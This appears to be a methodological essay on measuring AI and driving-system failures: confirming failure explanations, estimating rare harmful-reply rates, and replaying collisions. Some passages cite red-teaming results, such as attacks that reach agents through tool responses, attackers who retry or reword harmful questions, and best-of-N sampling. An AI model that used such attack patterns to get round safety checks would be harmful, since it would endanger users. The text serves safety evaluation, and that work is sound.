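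Most of ProbeAgent's published failure modes don't depend on the sibling test. The project collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, sorted them by cause into 565 groups, and wrote descriptions that fit 536 of them. Since 361 groups contain only one failure, at least 334 of the 536 descriptions rest on a single failure each. Sibling tests covered 161 groups, and 33 of those received the verdict "agent behavior". Two human annotators accepted 90% of a sample of descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. Their judgments show that the descriptions mostly fit the recorded runs, but not that the failures would happen again.

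Counting failures of each kind isn't enough either, because the counts depend on which tests the search ran. In one set of ProbeAgent's results, covering 16 of the combinations, five starting tasks account for about 94% of the groups. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar problem in ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. There, 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attack through the response of a service the agent had called, so the fact that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived that way doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them.

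### Other models and harnesses

ProbeAgent's results also show how far errors carry over when the model or harness changes. Huang, Ma and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differ only in model or only in harness. Three pairs ran different GPT-5.6 variants in the same harness, and six ran Claude Sonnet 5 in different harnesses. Four of the nine pairs shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs.

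This suggests that some errors persist when one part changes, but the overlap is small. Related pairs shared 0.67 groups on average. Timeouts explain some of this overlap. Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs in the Terminus 2 harness, compared with 12–13% in the three other harnesses. The harness pairs shared three groups in total, and only one remains if unfinished runs are excluded. The search also built different tasks for each agent as it ran, so an error may be missing from the second agent's list only because that agent never got a task that could expose it.

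A fairer comparison gives every agent the same tasks. Huang, Ma and colleagues did this with 18 runs per agent across five environments, and failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but 18 runs are too few to separate neighbouring versions of a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had different results seven times, with six favouring one model and one favouring the other (p = 0.13).

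### If the error doesn't recur

The 48 explanations with the verdict "task-specific" may not describe isolated failures. The verdict depends only on the siblings, so the error doesn't have to recur on the original task. A one-time slip would usually receive the same verdict as a failure that happens every time the agent attempts that task. Rerunning the original would distinguish the two, and it takes less work than building three valid siblings, which can require up to five rounds each. An error may also be too rare to appear in nine runs, as the table shows for one with a 10% chance per run.

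A more serious objection is that the explanation may be wrong. For example, an agent might read a very large file, compute a total and stop without saving the report. The explanation attributes the failure to the requirement to save a file, but the real cause is that the large input pushed the instruction out of the agent's limited memory. If the siblings also require a saved file but use small inputs, the agent saves every report and the verdict is "task-specific", although the agent would make the same error with any large file.

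Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that the record of a finished run isn't enough to tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point before the error, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. In one experiment they cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models then openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared as their own reasoning. Since the claim itself hadn't changed, the attributed source must have made the difference.

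*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that carry out security tasks. At a fixed point, one group of runs receives a message that removes the suspected obstacle, and another receives a similarly structured message with no useful content. The second message is needed because any interruption might change what an agent does. If only the useful message helps agents reach the next stage, the obstacle was a cause. The researchers also record whether each run reached the point of intervention, so that they don't count a run that went wrong earlier as evidence against the explanation. They ran the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then repeated it on Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same task, seeds and messages to see whether the effect carries over to a later model.

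ProbeAgent's explanations include a correction, but the procedure doesn't rerun the original task with the trigger removed. Combining that rerun with the sibling tests would separate the possibilities:

| Original task without the suspected trigger | Error recurs in siblings | Error doesn't recur in siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Error disappears | The trigger causes the error in several tasks | The trigger matters only in combination with something else in the original task |
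| Error remains | The agent makes this error with or without the trigger | The explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the extent of the failure is unknown |

The number of reruns this takes depends on the original failure rate. If the original fails 60% of the time, ten passes in a row without the trigger are convincing, because they would happen only about once in 10,000 attempts if the trigger had no effect. If the original fails 10% of the time, they would happen 35% of the time even if the trigger had no effect.

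The 48 verdicts are therefore a good reason not to redesign an agent around those explanations, but they don't justify dropping the original inputs from the repair list if those inputs still fail when rerun.

The engineer also shouldn't answer the objection by trying new explanations until one passes. If an error has a 10% chance of occurring in every run regardless of the trigger, testing five explanations, each with three new siblings, has a 63% chance of producing at least one "agent behavior" verdict. She should count every explanation she has tried as a separate test, just as she does with candidates.

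## Rare failures and what a failed confirmation means

A candidate that falls short of the consistency threshold usually leaves the repair list. The main objection to such thresholds is that a failure can be real even if it seldom recurs. In the blind search over 10,000 inputs, the 495 accidents each fail 5% of the time, and a threshold of four failures in ten runs removes nearly all of them. But if people used one of those inputs a million times, the system would fail about 50,000 times. The threshold separates frequent failures from infrequent ones, but it doesn't show that the infrequent ones are unimportant.

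### What ten passes rule out

Suppose a candidate passes all ten of its fresh runs. An input with failure rate $p$ does that with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 26%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still 26%. (The Wilson interval, which uses an approximation, ends at 28%.) For $n$ passes in a row, the bound is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

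where the approximation is good from about 30 runs upwards.

| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 happens about 100 times in a million uses, but ten runs will miss it 99.9% of the time. Ruling out a rate that high at the 95% confidence level takes about 30,000 passes in a row.

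Failing to confirm that a failure is frequent therefore doesn't show that it was noise. If the system really did fail in the run that put the input on the list, its failure rate under those conditions is above zero, however many later runs pass. To show that the candidate was noise, the engineer has to find something wrong with the original observation, such as an acceptable reply graded as a failure or a leftover file from an earlier test that caused the failure. She can only check this if the search saved the reply and the state of the machine. Without such a finding, she can accurately record "no failures in 10 fresh runs, rate probably below 26%", but not "false positive".

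### Failures that five runs missed

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how many failures a short test misses. The September 2026 preprint, by independent researchers, follows the earlier study that ran each prompt 100 times. The researchers ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test organised by risk categories from regulations and policies, five times each on two small models. In a separate experiment, they ran every prompt 150 times. A judge model labelled the replies.

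| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all replies, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over all replies, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that failed only in the 150 runs | 790 | 214 |

The extra runs hardly changed the overall failure rate, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five runs with Qwen, 16% failed in a later run.

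Of the 771 prompts that failed in Qwen's short test, 764 failed again at least once in the 150 runs. This is weak confirmation, because one failure in 150 is a very low threshold. An input that fails 2% of the time meets it 95% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time almost always does. If all 771 prompts had failed the short test by chance and had a true failure rate of only 5%, the result would have looked much the same.

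The short test provides better evidence that many of these prompts fail often. A 7.50% failure rate over 28,470 replies means about 2,135 failures, an average of 2.8 in five replies for each of the 771 prompts. Prompts with a 5% failure rate that failed at least once would average only 1.1 failures in five replies.

Some of the 790 hidden failures may be prompts that the judge misreads. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. By those labels, 81.1% of the replies the judge flagged were failures, and it flagged 76.0% of all the failures in the sample. The other 18.9% of flagged replies were false alarms. If that share is typical of Qwen's flagged replies, about 1.4% of all Qwen's replies were false alarms. If these were spread at random, 88% of the prompts would have had at least one flagged reply in 150 runs. Only 27% did, so the false alarms must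 be concentrated on certain prompts, as systematic errors are.

The long experiment took 854,100 replies per model, and Broadwater and Broadwater wanted to know whether a smaller follow-up could find the same failures. They trained a classifier on the five-run results to predict a prompt's chance of failing from its text, using a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning and 35 simple measurements, such as length and readability. To keep the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version trained only on prompts with other intents. They then ranked the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five runs.

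For Qwen, the top 10% of the classifier's ranking (493 prompts) contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures. That is 25.4%, compared with the 10% expected from choosing prompts at random. For Gemma, the figure was 18.7%. A much simpler method, which ranked prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, found 190 of Qwen's hidden failures in its top 10%. Both methods ranked most of the hidden failures lower than that. Of the prompts outside the classifier's top 10%, 13% went on to fail, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish safety.

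Testing a random tenth of the prompts is also a weak baseline. Running 493 prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 runs, enough to run each of the 4,923 prompts 15 more times. Fifteen runs catch 54% of inputs that fail 5% of the time and 14% of those that fail 1% of the time. If the ranking picks out rarer and less rare failures equally well, it beats spreading the runs evenly only for failure rates below about 2%.

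### Estimating a small rate without brute force

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) separates three tasks in safety testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also stresses that finding one failure doesn't give its probability. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% by running the system repeatedly, an engineer would need to see about 100 failures, which takes a million runs.

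*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by sampling from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make such a model by adding a fixed vector to the internal activations of the model they are testing. The vector is the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe examples, so adding it makes harmful replies more likely. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are replies from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

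$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the altered model does so 20% of the time, with each harmful reply 2,000 times more likely than before. Each harmful reply from the altered model then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, which adds up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's failure rate. If the engineer drew 500 replies from the original model instead, she would see no failures 95% of the time.

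The ratio varies between replies, and a few large ratios can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues report savings of 10 to 20 times over direct sampling. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct runs per question. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those runs contain only one failure on average, so the check is weak for the rarest failures. The estimate also tends to be too low if the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of harmful reply that the original produces. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often don't have.

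When Llama 3.1 8B answered 313 harmful questions once each, always taking the most likely word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. As with best-of-N attacks, rare judge errors add up over so many replies. A random false alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would flag 63% of the questions even if the model never failed.

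*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes every word from the original model but spends more of the runs on replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. With a budget of 100 replies, for example, the program starts 100 empty replies and gives each a weight of 0.01. The model extends every reply by a fixed number of tokens, and the program then sorts the unfinished replies into groups. Early on, it groups them by the model's internal activations, because the first few words rarely show whether a reply will fail. Later, it groups them by the judge's score.

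Suppose 96 replies look harmless and 4 look worrying, so the groups have total weights of 0.96 and 0.04. The program makes 50 copies from each group, choosing the reply for each copy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Each copy gets an equal share of its group's weight, which is $0.96/50 = 0.0192$ in the harmless group and $0.04/50 = 0.0008$ in the worrying one. The model then continues all 100 copies, choosing new words for each, and the program repeats the sorting and copying until the replies are complete. It adds up the weights of the harmful replies to estimate the failure rate. If the program sorts only once and the only harmful replies are 5 copies from the worrying group, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0008$, or 0.4%.

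The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, because copying never changes a group's total weight. But poor groups make it much less precise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a tiny model that writes children's stories, using it to estimate how often the model continued one opening with toxic text. To match the precision of direct sampling, the method needed about half as many runs with useful groups and more than five times as many with random groups.

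Even the better versions were imprecise. Each estimate used 14,336 replies, and the standard deviation between estimates was larger than the failure rate, which was about 1.24 in 100,000. That reference rate is also uncertain, since it comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's estimates varied less than those from direct sampling would at a failure rate of 0.25%, but not at 2.6% or 3.8%.

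Its main advantage may be that the engineer can reuse the replies if she later broadens the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, estimates from two methods that sample from an altered model, one of them by Angell and colleagues, were about 60% too low. The altered models had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure.

Importance sampling and weighted ensembles estimate the failure rate of an input the engineer already has. To learn about inputs nobody has tested, she can extrapolate from the ones that fail most often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a failure rate $p$ for each query in a test set and convert it to a score,

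$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure rate of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in $\psi$ means it shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, to 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should fail about 1.7% of the time, even though the worst of the 1,000 tested has a failure rate of only one in 10,000.

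Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that ask Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, the failure rate was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test set, and attackers can easily break that assumption by adapting their wording.

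### Replaying a failure

With a saved random seed, log or set of messages, an engineer can see a failure again without waiting for it to recur. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's modules exchange messages. One module, the planner, decides the car's path from messages about its location, traffic lights and the expected movements of other road users. Given exactly the same messages, the planner always plans the same path. But the timing of messages varies slightly in a live simulation, so the planner can make different decisions when an engineer reruns a scenario.

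Huai and colleagues generated 6,158 scenarios with eight search tools, and 658 ended in a collision. They then ran each scenario nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and 471 recurred in all nine.

Their tool, DeFT, records the messages and infers which ones the planner used for each path. It rules out messages sent after the path appeared, favors recent messages over old ones, and uses the fact that the planner never returns to a message older than one it has already used. DeFT then runs the planner alone on the inferred messages and checks whether the new path is close enough to the recorded one. It reproduced the faulty path for all 658 collisions, every time.

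As with a fixed seed, this doesn't mean the failure rate is 100%. The replay is good evidence that the planner chooses a dangerous path when it receives those messages, and the engineer can use it to find out why. How often the planner receives them depends on the timing that the replay holds fixed, so she still needs fresh runs of the whole scenario to estimate the failure rate. After a repair, the replay can show whether the planner still makes the same mistake, though the planner may make a similar one if the messages arrive slightly differently.

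### Deciding about a rejected candidate

Whether a rare failure is worth pursuing depends on how often the input fails, how often people will use it, and how much harm each failure does. Let $m$ be the number of times a year that users will give the system this input, or one very like it. Let $L$ be the number of such failures a year that the organisation can accept. Severity determines $L$, which might be in the thousands for a clumsy sentence and 0.01 for a death. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

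$$p^* = \frac{L}{m}$$

The engineer compares $p^*$ with the confidence interval from her fresh runs. If the whole interval is above $p^*$, the failure needs attention, whether or not it meets the consistency threshold. If the whole interval is below $p^*$, she can drop the candidate. If $p^*$ falls inside the interval, the candidate is unresolved, and she can run it more often, use one of the methods for small rates, or repair it if that takes less work than measuring it. She should set $L$ before the reruns, so that the results don't influence how severe a failure seems.

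For example, in one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, the test car comes up behind a stationary vehicle near a traffic light and drives around it. In some simulations, it then pulls up beside another car that is waiting for the light, turns left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hits that car. In 16 of 20 simulations, it stays behind the waiting car and avoids the collision. If the failure rate is 20%, a test that requires at least four failures in ten runs has an 88% chance of rejecting the scenario. An engineer who saw two failures in ten fresh runs would reject it, even though the Wilson interval for its failure rate would run from 6% to 51%.

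Suppose a fleet of these cars meets this situation 500 times a year, and the company accepts at most one such collision in ten years. Then $L$ is 0.1, and $p^*$ is 1 in 5,000. The lower end of the interval is nearly 300 times $p^*$. The simulator may exaggerate the failure rate, because messages may arrive with different timing in a real car. But even if the real rate were a hundredth of the lower end, it would still be almost three times the acceptable rate. The engineer should investigate this candidate even though it failed the test, and she can start by replaying the planner's decision to pull up beside the waiting car.

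If the failure were only the car stopping too far behind the line, the company might accept 300 cases a year. Then $p^*$ would be 60%, which is above the whole interval, and she could drop the candidate based on the same two failures in ten runs.

The number of uses is often the hardest part to estimate. Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimises for failures can find ones too rare to come up in practice. If the input is a string of odd words that no user would type, $m$ may be near zero. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, a study from the driverless-car company Waymo, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) therefore prioritise failures in situations that are likely in real driving. They also favour new kinds of failure, because engineers are usually already working on the known ones.

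Attackers choose the input and can retry it as often as they like. With a failure rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of success within 69 attempts. For attackers, $m$ should be the number of attempts they could realistically make, not the number of times ordinary users would type the prompt.

Rewording can also change the failure rate by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful reply about once in eight million runs, but 28% of the time for the worst rewording. The selection effect probably makes the worst of 25 estimates somewhat too high, but it can't explain a difference this large. Before dropping a candidate whose failure would be severe, the engineer should test several rewordings as well as the original.

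The rule keeps nearly every severe candidate on the list, because showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 passes in a row, which is rarely possible for hundreds of candidates. She can still decide which ones to work on first by multiplying each candidate's estimated failure rate by its number of uses and the harm per failure. If she used the observed rate, every candidate that never failed in the fresh runs would score zero and fall to the bottom, regardless of severity. The shrunken estimate avoids this. In the earlier example of 252 candidates, it was 10% for those that passed all five runs, so a candidate that could cause a death would still rank far above one that often causes a spelling mistake.
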